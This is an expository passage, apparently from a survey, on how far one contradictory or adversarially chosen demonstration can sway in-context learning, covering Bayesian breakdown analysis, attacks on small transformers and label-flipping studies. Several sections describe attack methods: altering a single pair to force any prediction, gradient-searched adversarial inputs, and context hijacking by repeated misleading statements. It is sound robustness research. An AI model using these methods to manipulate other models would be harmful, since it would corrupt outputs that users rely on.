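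The formula sets no limit on how negative a term can be. Suppose $A$ is "give the nationality", $B$ is "give the occupation", and the two have equal priors. If each of three good demonstrations is 100 times as probable under $A$ as under $B$, together they favour $A$ by a million to one. A fourth demonstration gives "physicist" for Marie Curie, which has probability 0.5 under $B$ and one in a billion under $A$. The odds are now 500 to 1 in favour of $B$. If the probability under $A$ were exactly zero, the posterior probability of $A$ would be zero however many good demonstrations the prompt contained, and the breakdown count would be 1 for a prompt of any length.

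Xie and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that, under the intended task, every move between hidden states and every word has some minimum probability. This limits the damage a wrong demonstration can do, but the limit is very high. The probabilities of possible next words add up to one, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the guaranteed minimum for a word must be below 1 in 50,000. For a wrong demonstration of three words, it is below 1 in $10^{14}$. Each additional word lowers the minimum further and so raises the limit.

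### Allowing for mistakes

A much lower ceiling comes from assuming that some examples are simply wrong. Take a task with two labels, and suppose the learner believes that each label has a probability $e$ of being an error. On an input where rules $A$ and $B$ disagree, a label that contradicts $A$ has probability $e$ under $A$ and $1-e$ under $B$. Its pull away from $A$ is therefore

$$\log\frac{1-e}{e},$$

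which is $\log 19\approx 2.94$ for $e=0.05$ and $\log 99\approx 4.60$ for $e=0.01$. As $e$ approaches zero the ceiling disappears, and the learner is back to the one that a single impossible example can ruin.

With $e=0.05$, seven labels that support $A$ and one that contradicts it leave a net six in favour. If the priors are equal, the odds on $A$ are $19^6$, or about 47 million to 1. The contradictory label divides the odds by 19, but the probability of $A$ is still so close to 1 that nobody would notice a change in behaviour. A Bayesian learner would be unsure at that ratio only if it treated the labels as nearly random or had a strong prior against $A$. With an error rate of 45%, for example, the odds are just 3.3 to 1. Real language models can still go wrong at seven to one, as a later section describes.

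With equal priors, the error rate $e$ affects the learner's confidence but not which rule it favours. Every label on which the rules disagree has the same weight, so the learner favours the rule that matches most of them. Changing its choice takes three bad labels substituted for three of five good ones, the same number as for the median. When the priors are unequal, $e$ also strongly affects which rule the learner favours. In the table, a clear instruction makes the intended rule 1,000 times as probable as its rival before any examples. The last column covers the opposite case, where someone wants to teach a rule that the prior disfavours by 1,000 to 1.

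| Assumed error rate | Pull of one label | Bad replacements needed to overturn five good labels | Good labels needed to teach the disfavoured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 5 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.10 | more than 5 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the learner follows the instruction even if all five labels are wrong. But it needs seven correct labels to learn something unexpected, while a learner that gives each label more weight needs two or three.

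### The number game

Labels are a simple case because every label counts equally. In general, a contradictory example can outweigh several supporting ones, as a game from psychology helps show. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people one or more numbers that satisfied a hidden rule and asked how likely other numbers up to 100 were to satisfy it too. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although "even numbers" also fits all four.

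The four examples would be a strange coincidence if the rule were "even numbers". If examples are drawn at random from the numbers that satisfy a rule, each number's probability is one divided by how many such numbers there are. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 6 powers of two, from 2 to 64. Each example is therefore $50/6\approx 8.3$ times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and the four together are $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800, times as likely. A full Bayesian model with 5,083 candidate rules accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 47% for a model that always chose the smallest rule consistent with the examples. The calculation assumes random drawing, so unusual examples chosen deliberately, which a later section discusses, need a different one.

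Adding 10 to the examples makes the probability of the whole set zero under the powers-of-two rule, because 10 isn't a power of two. This erases the rule's 4,800-to-1 lead and makes "even numbers" certain.

A version of the game in Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, includes an error rate. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples are random numbers from 1 to 100, so the probability of example $x$ under a rule that accepts the set $C$ is

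$$p(x\mid C)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[x\in C]}{|C|}+\frac{\varepsilon}{100},$$

where $\mathbf 1[x\in C]$ is 1 if $x$ is in the set and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a power of two has probability $0.95/6+0.0005\approx 0.1588$ under the first rule and $0.95/50+0.0005=0.0195$ under the second. Each of the four good examples now favours powers of two by 8.15, and all four by about 4,400. The number 10 has probability 0.0005 under powers of two and 0.0195 under even numbers, which is a factor of 39 the other way. Powers of two still lead by $4{,}400/39$, or about 110 to 1.

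So one stray number no longer decides the result, but it cancels the evidence from 1.75 good ones ($\log 39/\log 8.15$). If the priors are equal, adding two stray even numbers leaves powers of two ahead by about 3 to 1, and adding a third puts even numbers ahead by about 13 to 1. An adversary who can overwrite good examples needs to replace only two to put even numbers ahead.

An error does less harm when it fits neither rule than when a rival rule explains it well. If the extra number is 87, its probability is 0.0005 under both rules, so the odds between them stay at 4,400 to 1.

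Whether the learner treats 10 as a mistake depends on its prior as well as the error rate. Ellis lists "odds but also 16" as a possible rule for the single example 16, and someone could similarly propose "powers of two, and also 10". That rule accepts seven numbers and explains all five examples without an error. By the formula above, the examples are about 147 times more probable under it than under plain powers of two. The learner will therefore treat 10 as a mistake only if its prior makes such patched-up rules more than 147 times less probable. This is the earlier problem of telling an atypical example from a mistaken one, though in this game the answer hardly matters because the two rules differ only on 10.

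### Extreme values and heavy tails

For measurements, the shape of the error distribution plays the role of the error rate. Given the earlier summaries of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 500 words, a learner that assumes normally distributed errors and has no prior preference will put its best guess for the intended length at the mean, 139.6 words. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012), a review of fifty years of work on the problem, describes this kind of compromise as typical of normal models, and as unrealistic when the result conflicts with every source of information. The normal distribution has light tails, so huge errors are almost impossible under it. The learner therefore treats it as more likely that all five summaries missed by a lot than that one of them missed by 450 words.

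With a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's $t$, one huge error is unusual but believable. The pull of an example at distance $r$ from the estimate is the slope of its log-likelihood, which is

$$\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\ \text{ for normal errors},\qquad \frac{(d+1)\,r}{d s^2+r^2}\ \text{ for a } t \text{ distribution},$$

where $\sigma$ and $s$ set the scale and $d$, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are. The normal pull grows without limit, like the influence function of the mean. The $t$ pull rises until $r=s\sqrt d$ and then falls back towards zero. With $d=1$ and $s=2$, a summary two words off has a pull of 0.5, while one 450 words off has a pull of about 0.004. The most probable intended length is then 49.5 words, just as it would be without the fifth summary. An adversary facing this learner should submit a summary that is slightly too long.

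Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to a remark by Bruno de Finetti in 1961. In 1973 Dawid worked out conditions on the tails under which an observation that is far enough away does not affect the learner's conclusions, and in 1979 O'Hagan found conditions that are easier to check. This property is now called asymptotic outlier rejection. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, define it to mean that the posterior (the updated probabilities) converges to what it would have been without the outliers as they move infinitely far from the other data.

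The effect of several outliers depends on how their combined credence compares with that of the other examples and the prior. Credence is Andrade and O'Hagan's measure of how fast a density's tail falls off. A density that falls off like $|x|^{-c}$ has credence $c$, so a $t$ distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom has credence $d+1$. The credences of observations that agree with one another add up, so if two groups of examples with equal tails lie very far apart, the posterior follows the larger group, which is the majority rule again. A normal prior has infinite credence, so it outweighs any number of $t$-distributed examples that are far enough away.

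With a prior like that, the estimate can't grow without bound even if every example is bad. *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities* (2011) therefore equates outlier rejection with a breakdown point of 1, which it calls "a rather extreme value" by the standards of ordinary robust statistics. The paper adds a second measure, the worst-case displacement as the sample grows, to distinguish such methods from estimators that are robust only because their output is capped at a fixed limit.

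Heavy tails give good protection against outliers when the learner estimates a centre, such as the intended length, but weaker protection when it estimates a scale, such as how much lengths may vary. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that, for a scale, the learner rejects an outlier only partially. The outlier's exact size stops mattering, but its presence still shifts the posterior towards larger scales.

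Bad inputs are worse. Pia and Vanhatalo study models in which an expected count depends exponentially on an input, for example

$$\text{expected words}=\exp(w_1+w_2\times\text{pages}).$$

If someone mistypes a page count as an enormous number, any positive $w_2$ predicts an almost infinitely long summary and any negative $w_2$ predicts an empty one. Only $w_2=0$ is compatible with a summary of ordinary length. Pia and Vanhatalo prove that the posterior for $w_2$ concentrates at zero as the input grows, even in models that resist outlying counts. One typing error could leave the learner certain that summary length has nothing to do with document length. This is a severe form of leverage, because the learner becomes more confident as it goes wrong. They propose a mixture of two such models as a remedy. In data on polar bears in the Kara Sea, they found that even a moderate outlier from one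 corrupted satellite image could change the results considerably.

All of these theorems are about small statistical models. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the results they review "do not begin to address" models as complex as those routinely used in practice, and a language model is far more complex than those.

### How well does the account fit real models?

If every demonstration agrees, the Bayesian account makes a definite prediction. The log odds rise in a straight line with the number of demonstrations, so the probability of the intended behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this into a formula that one can fit to data. After $n$ demonstrations, the expected probability of the next correct one is

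$$\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}.$$

Here $P^+$ is the probability of a demonstration under its own task, $P^-$ is its probability under other tasks, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the corresponding priors. $K$ measures how much updating one demonstration causes. If $P^+=0.9$, $P^-=0.3$, $\rho^+=0.1$, $\rho^-=0.9$ and $K=1$, the probability starts at 36% and reaches 60% after two demonstrations and 84% after four. If $K$ is 0.5 instead, it takes four demonstrations to reach 60%.

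Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers trained on text from five known hidden Markov models. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which was correct, and $K$ rose with the length of the examples. They also fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The formula's error was 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for a power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a bounded power law.

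The advantage disappeared on real models. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error in fitting the curves was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula, 16.0% for the logistic curve, and only slightly higher for the other two. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian. The fits are weak evidence for the Bayesian account because the other curves fit about as well.

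In real models, evidence also seems to accumulate more slowly than a straight line. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log odds of a target behaviour after $N$ demonstrations as

$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the prior log odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts it as examples pile up. When $b$ is negative, the behaviour becomes more likely than not at

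$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The discount makes this switching point sensitive to the prior. If $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the learner switches at 9 demonstrations with a prior of $b=-3$ and at 16 with $b=-4$. Without the discount, it would switch at 3 and 4.

On five sets of yes-or-no questions, predictions for Llama-3.1-8B (a fairly small open model) correlated at 0.98 with its actual behaviour, and predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. The experiments also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. In the formula, steering adds a constant to $b$. The predictions were for steering strengths left out of the fit, so they are a better test of whether prior and evidence add together than of whether the formula works for new numbers of demonstrations.

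Another task was closer to ordinary specification by examples. The model had to classify sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations switched the meanings of the three labels around, which contradicted the model's training. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more demonstrations before it switched than in the yes-or-no tasks. Either a strong prior for the usual meanings or weak evidence from each demonstration would explain that.

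Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 randomly chosen prompts at each setting, and note that it describes averages better than raw behaviour. The average curve could be smooth even if a single demonstration has most of the effect in individual prompts.

The larger gap is that every label in these prompts agreed with the target behaviour, just as Arora and colleagues assume a list of identical examples. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues does suggest what a mixed prompt should do, because it scores a behaviour by counting the labels that contradict it. If $m$ of $N$ two-way labels are contradictory, the log odds become

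$$b+\gamma N^{-\alpha}(N-2m).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, seven good labels contribute $2.65\gamma$. An eighth good label raises this to $2.83\gamma$, but a contradictory one lowers it to $2.12\gamma$, a change nearly three times as large. Under this discount, another label that agrees adds little information, while one that disagrees is still informative. Models may well behave this way, but the prediction assumes that the discount depends only on the length of the prompt, and the study does not test it with mixed prompts.

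Clean prompts, in which every label follows the intended rule, can't settle how far one odd example should move a learner, however well a formula fits them. Suppose two learners are choosing between the intended rule and a rival. The first assumes a 5% error rate, so each good label multiplies the odds on the intended rule by $0.95/0.05=19$. The second assumes that the intended rule never produces a wrong label and that the rival produces the intended label one time in 19, so each good label also multiplies the odds by 19. One contradictory label then divides the first learner's odds by 19 but reduces the second's to zero.

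## Do transformers trained on simple problems resist a bad example?

Whether a learner can absorb a contradictory example depends on whether it allows for mistakes in the examples. It is hard to tell whether a large language model does, because its training text is vast and nobody knows how many errors it contains. Researchers generate all the training data for a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) themselves, so they know whether that data included any bad examples.

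The usual test problem is a larger version of the rule that linked summary length to pages. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) used 20 unknown weights. For each prompt, a program draws a new weight vector $w$ and 40 inputs $x_i$ of 20 numbers each, then computes the labels $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ without noise. The model sees the 40 pairs and a final input, the query $x_q$, and has to predict $w\cdot x_q$. Memorising answers doesn't help because the weights change with every prompt, so the model must infer the rule from the pairs. This is in-context learning with numbers instead of words, and each pair is a demonstration.

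### One altered pair is enough for a single layer

Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of a prompt. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into positive weights that add up to one. A linear transformer omits the softmax, which makes it simple enough to analyse exactly.

Earlier researchers had shown that a single linear layer trained on this problem learns to perform one step of gradient descent, which improves a guess by moving it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the guess is $w=0$, the error $\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$ has gradient $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$. With $M$ pairs, the trained layer predicts

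$$\hat y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^{\top}W x_q,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of trained numbers that rescales the step.

Each pair adds one term to the sum, and no term has a maximum size. The prediction is an average and has the same weakness as the mean. An adversary who wants the prediction to be $y_{\text{bad}}$ can replace the first pair with any $(x_{\text{adv}},y_{\text{adv}})$ that satisfies

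$$y_{\text{adv}}\,x_{\text{adv}}^{\top}Wx_q=M\,y_{\text{bad}}-\sum_{i=2}^{M}y_i\,x_i^{\top}Wx_q .$$

The right-hand side is a single known number. The adversary can take an ordinary random input and solve for the label, which works unless $x_{\text{adv}}^{\top}Wx_q$ is zero. The adversary can also keep any nonzero label and choose an input along $Wx_q$ with the right length. Anwar and colleagues prove that one such replacement, at any position, can force any prediction, so the breakdown count is 1 for prompts of any length. This holds at every stage of training, so training longer on the same data doesn't help.

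Suppose the single weight is 2, $W=1$, and the inputs are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 with labels 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2. Every product $y_ix_i$ is 2, so the prediction for a query of 1 is also 2. Changing the last label to 492 raises the prediction to $(8+492)/5=100$. Changing the last input to 246 instead, with its label still 2, has the same effect.

Least squares has the same flaw, because its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels. In the example, the label of 492 moves its prediction to 100 as well. Least squares does withstand a change to the input alone, because it divides by the sum of the squared inputs. If the last input becomes $x$ and its label stays at 2, the estimated weight is $(8+2x)/(4+x^2)$, which is between −0.12 and 2.12 for every $x$.

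### How many bad pairs the best method could survive

For 40 pairs and 20 weights, Rousseeuw's bound for regression gives a best possible breakdown count of 11. When the labels have no noise, choosing the weights that fit the most pairs exactly achieves this count.

A program could find the true weights by repeatedly picking 20 pairs at random, solving for the weights, and checking how many other pairs agree. With ten bad pairs, about one random set in 4,600 contains none of them, so the search is quick at this size, but it soon becomes impractical as the number of weights grows. Noisy labels present a similar obstacle. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) notes that one estimator, which maximises regression depth, achieves the best possible error rate but is computationally intractable.

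The prompt therefore contains enough information to survive ten bad pairs, and the linear layer fails at one because of how it combines them.

### Transformers with the GPT-2 design

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early language model. Their standard version had eight layers, softmax attention and about 6.4 million parameters. No formula exists for attacking such a model, so they searched for attacks. They picked some pairs at random, set the part under attack to zero, and adjusted it over 100 gradient steps to bring the prediction as close as possible to the answer that an unrelated weight vector would give.

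Altering a single input was enough to get very close to the target. Altering only labels generally took several pairs. Altering both parts of a pair worked slightly better than altering the input alone.

The result for labels doesn't show that the models can withstand one bad label. When Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search against least squares, altering one label was again much less effective than altering one input, although algebra shows that one label can move the least-squares prediction by any amount. The search didn't go far enough. With 40 pairs and 20 weights, a label typically enters the prediction with a coefficient of about 0.16, so an adversary has to change a label by about 60 to move the prediction by 10. Ordinary labels have a standard deviation of 4.5. The search against the transformers may also have stopped short, so "several" is an upper limit on their breakdown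 count for labels.

Altered pairs computed from the formula for the linear layer did not make the GPT-2-style models give the adversary's chosen answer, but they did cause large errors. These attacks therefore succeeded with one pair if breakdown means giving a bad answer, but failed if it means giving the adversary's chosen answer.

The training data makes this fragility less surprising. In every training prompt, all 40 pairs fitted the same rule exactly. A Bayesian learner trained on such prompts would put the error rate at zero, so if one pair contradicted the rest, it would assign every possible rule a probability of zero. Bayes' rule is then undefined, so training on clean prompts does little to determine how the model responds to a contradiction.

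The attacks that Anwar and colleagues copied from one model to another fit this explanation. Altered prompts that fooled one model with three or six layers usually fooled another of the same size trained from a different random start. They seldom transferred between larger models, although the models were about equally accurate on clean prompts. Altered inputs also transferred better from least squares to the transformers than in the other direction, which suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

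### Training on altered prompts

If clean training data are the problem, adding bad examples should help. In adversarial training, researchers attack the model while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. Anwar and colleagues did this with one or three altered pairs per prompt, using only five gradient steps per attack to save time.

Adversarial training worked well. Models trained against three altered pairs also became much more robust to seven, especially when the training attacks had changed inputs. Seven is below the theoretical limit of 11, so this robustness is possible in principle, but it is impressive because robust regression is hard even for algorithms designed for it. Nobody has worked out what procedure the models learned.

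Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to a normally trained model worked about as well as training adversarially from the start for 500,000 steps. Training against altered labels gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts very little, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately.

These tests used a stronger search than the training did, with 100 steps instead of five, but a better attack might still find prompts that break the model. Training also has to use the kind of attack the model will face. For instance, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models trained against a perturbed query with clean demonstrations, which gives little evidence about whether they would resist a bad demonstration.

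### Longer prompts and deeper models

Anwar and colleagues found that altering a fixed number of pairs was less effective in longer prompts. When they altered a fixed proportion instead, robustness was about the same at every prompt length.

Averaging would produce this pattern. In the linear layer, each pair's term is divided by $M$, so doubling the length of the prompt halves the effect of a given change to one pair. Doubling the number of altered pairs as well restores the effect. The formal breakdown count is still 1, since the adversary can use a bigger label, but a longer prompt requires a more extreme one. In practice, adding good demonstrations helps against someone who can insert only one bad one, but adding more demonstrations from a source in which one in ten is bad doesn't help.

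Extra layers gave no consistent improvement in these experiments, which covered models with 2 to 16 layers. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that deeper models are more robust to a different threat, statements that are true but misleading. Asked for Rafael Nadal's best sport, GPT-2 models correctly answer "tennis", but they switch to "basketball" if the prompt first repeats enough times that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model switched after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer one after 8 and the 36-layer one after 11. The larger models are also wider, so the difference may not be due to depth alone.

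Li and colleagues' theory does isolate the effect of depth. They study a linear transformer that sorts inputs into two classes and has learned roughly where the boundary lies. The test prompt contains only $N$ copies of one misleading example, which lies at the boundary, close to the query but with the opposite label. An $L$-layer model can perform $L$ steps of gradient descent, starting from what it learned in training. They show that the best step size is proportional to $1/(nL)$, where $n$ is the number of examples in a training prompt, so deeper models take more but smaller steps.

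Each step shrinks the gap between the model's output on the misleading example and that example's label. If the inputs have $d$ coordinates and we ignore constants and logarithms, the share of the gap left after $L$ steps is

$$\Big(1-\frac{a}{L}\Big)^{L},\qquad a=\frac{Nd}{n}.$$

The more of the gap is left, the more of the model's original answer survives, and the lower the upper bound on its error rate. The formula gives these values:

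| Layers | $a=0.25$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 56% | 25% |
| 8 | 78% | 60% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 78% | 61% | 37% |

A second layer helps a lot when there are many misleading copies, but further layers soon add little. If $a=0.5$, doubling the length of the training prompts raises the share for a single layer from 50% to 75%, more than adding any number of layers could. In experiments with trained linear transformers, deeper models and those trained on longer prompts kept their accuracy for longer, but enough misleading examples reduced it to 50%, the same as guessing.

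The two studies don't really contradict each other. The misleading example has an ordinary size and a label of 1 or −1, so one copy has a limited effect, and smaller steps reduce it further. An adversary who can choose any numbers can compensate for smaller steps. The prompts also differ. Those of Li and colleagues contain no good examples, so their experiment measures how much misleading context it takes to override what the model learned in training.

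### The same formula with flipped labels

The linear layer that breaks with one altered pair can be very robust if errors only flip labels. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained a classifier that uses the same formula, an average of the products $y_ix_i$ followed by a trained matrix. The inputs come from two clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the label, 1 or −1, shows which cloud an input came from. Given 20 examples in 500 dimensions, each with a 20% chance of a wrong label, the model still reached 100% accuracy on clean queries.

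This is because flipping a label only reverses the sign of one ordinary term. With $m$ of the 20 labels flipped, the average of the products is about $(1-2m/20)\mu$. This average gets shorter as $m$ grows but points the right way until $m$ reaches 10. If the clouds are far enough apart, the breakdown count is therefore about half the examples, as in a majority vote.

Chandrupatla and colleagues also report good results with a 40% chance of error, although accuracy during training never reached 100% at that level. No method could reach 100%, because more than half of the 20 labels will be wrong in about 13% of prompts, and exactly half in another 12%. The two clouds are mirror images of each other, so nothing in such a prompt shows which labelling is right. The best possible accuracy is therefore about 81%.

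The distance between the clouds matters too. In a harder version with 1,500 dimensions and errors in 20% of the query labels as well, accuracy was about 50% when the clouds were close together and 80% when they were far apart. Because 20% of the query labels were wrong, 80% is the maximum.

*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) reports a similar limit. The accuracy of linear transformers dropped sharply once outliers made up more than half of the examples, while three-layer transformers with softmax attention avoided the drop. When most examples are bad, a model can stay accurate only if it can identify the bad ones by something other than how many examples agree, such as an unusual feature it has learned to discount.

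### Errors that agree and errors that scatter

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 29, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 28. Each prompt has a hidden rule $z=ax+by$ and up to 32 examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$. In long prompts, a four-layer model still performed well with about 40% of the labels wrong, while a two-layer model failed with far fewer wrong labels.

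The two models had learned different methods. The two-layer model looks for an earlier example whose inputs are a multiple of the new ones. If the rule is $z=2x+3y$, the example $(1,2)$ has the label 8, so the answer for $(3,6)$ is $3\times 8=24$. This method relies on a single example, so one wrong label can make the answer wrong. The four-layer model starts the same way, but after about ten examples it switches to combining several of them. For $(3,5)$, it can add the labels of $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, which are 8 and 13, to get 21. A simple sum would be wrong if either label were wrong, so the model must also compare or average different combinations. He and colleagues suspect that it uses a weighted average. Depth helped here because it made a better method possible, which extra layers apparently did not do in the regression experiments.

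The task also makes wrong labels easier to tolerate. Two suitable examples are enough to determine $a$ and $b$, so with 13 of 32 labels wrong, the 19 correct ones are far more than necessary. In the regression problem, 40% contamination would leave 24 good pairs to determine 20 weights. If the wrong labels are random, they don't support any one rival rule. A typical rival fits only about one example in 29, so it would match one or two of the 32, while the true rule matches at least 19. An adversary could instead make all 13 wrong labels follow the same rival rule, which would be a much harder test. He and colleagues put the errors at random positions and did not look for the most damaging ones.

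Scattered errors did little harm in another classification task, described in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026). Each label had a 30% chance of being changed to a random wrong class. The transformers still performed about as well as standard methods and learned almost the same procedure as they did without noise. This procedure repeatedly shifts points towards weighted averages of the others, so errors in different directions tend to cancel out.

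In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the unwanted examples all agree. Their prompts began with up to 20 examples of a linear function and then switched to a quadratic one, which the model had to predict. Every example was correct for its own function. With no linear examples, three quadratic ones brought the error close to zero. The more linear examples came first, the larger the error, and extra quadratic examples helped less and less. The same happened when the order was reversed. When there were only a few quadratic examples, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase in error.

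### When the best rule for clean data is fragile

Flipping 1% of the labels can break a model trained on a task where relying on one example works well. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, trained a single softmax attention head to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. Each example is a random number with the label 1 if it is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. With clean labels, the largest number labelled 1 estimates the threshold with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ examples, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for a typical average. The head learned to approximate this estimate by giving each example $(X,Y)$ an attention weight proportional to $e^{\lambda Y+\mu X}$, with large values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

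A maximum has a breakdown count of 1. The noise test used $\mu=40$. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an example at 0.95 is wrongly labeled 1. That example gets $e^{40\times0.45}=e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times the weight of a correct one at 0.5, so the estimate jumps to about 0.95.

Longer prompts make this worse because they are more likely to contain such an error. With a threshold of 0.5 and a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one number above the threshold has the wrong label is 15% for 32 examples and over 99% for 1,000. Le and colleagues found that random flips at this rate caused large errors that persisted however long the prompt was. Flipping half of the labels very close to the threshold did little harm because a wrong label there moves the maximum only slightly.

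This model used softmax attention, so softmax doesn't guarantee robustness either. Softmax can spread weight over many examples or put nearly all of it on one, and concentrating it on one may be more accurate when the training data is clean.

### What the training prompts contained

The four-layer arithmetic model withstood wrong labels without any special training, so models don't always need errors in their training data to learn this resistance. Its task has many spare examples, and combining them is also the best way to answer clean prompts. For thresholds, the best rule for clean prompts depends on a single example, so training would reward a safer rule only if the data were noisy. The regression models are in between, since they have spare pairs but clean training doesn't reward using them for checking, while adversarial training does.

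Variety in training doesn't always help. Rød and colleagues compared three training schedules. One used linear functions and then only quadratic ones, another used linear functions and then a mixture of both, and the third used a random choice of the two throughout. The model trained on the random schedule recovered least well when a prompt switched from one type of function to the other. The model trained on quadratic functions last recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratic examples, but it did noticeably worse at switching to linear ones, partly because it had lost some of its earlier ability with linear functions. None of the schedules included prompts that switched functions midway, so no model had been trained to ignore earlier examples.

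### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that the same transformer design can become fragile or robust to bad examples depending on its training. They can't provide a breakdown count for a language model, because the conditions differ. The adversary in the regression experiments could set inputs to any real number and use the model's own gradients to choose them. Someone editing a text prompt has to choose from a fixed vocabulary and often has no access to the model's internals. Besides the examples, a language model may also have an instruction and prior knowledge of the task, whereas the regression models had only what they had learned about the distribution of the weights.

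Language models also differ from the small models in their training. Ordinary text contains mistakes, corrections and changes of subject, so a language model has probably had some training in handling inconsistent evidence. That could make it more robust than a model trained on perfect data, but we can't work out how much more from the small models. Anwar and colleagues urge caution in interpreting their results because linear regression is so simple, and Rød and colleagues say their results are not a quantitative claim about frontier models.

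Giving a large model the same toy problem doesn't fully close the gap. Chandrupatla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, their classification task as lists of decimals. Its accuracy varied a lot between settings even when all the labels were correct, so a breakdown count measured this way might mostly reflect how well the model handles long lists of numbers.

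## How much does one contradictory demonstration change a language model's answers?

One of the first careful experiments on this question suggested that wrong demonstrations hardly matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models 16 demonstrations of familiar tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced every label with one picked at random from the possible labels. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, which had between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

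When there are only two possible labels, random ones are right about half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple-choice tasks, although it lost nearly 10 points in classification. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the demonstrated texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and for models that predict the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

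Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that these averages hid large differences between tasks. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between prompts with all labels right and prompts with all labels wrong. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. By that estimate, one wrong label among 16 lowers accuracy by about 2 points, which is easy to miss.

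On datasets where wrong labels did little harm, the model often barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, flipped the labels and looked only at cases where the model beat guessing with the unflipped ones. In those cases, flipping usually made performance significantly worse.

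Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 32 demonstrations of each of six two-label tasks and flipped a growing share of the labels. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it was mostly giving the reversed answers. Size can't fully explain this, because the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. That agrees with Yoo and colleagues, who found that sensitivity to wrong labels rose with model size but levelled off at about 6 billion parameters.

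The effect of flipped labels also depends on training. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while versions with extra training on following instructions never did worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that this training strengthens a model's reliance on the usual meanings of the labels.

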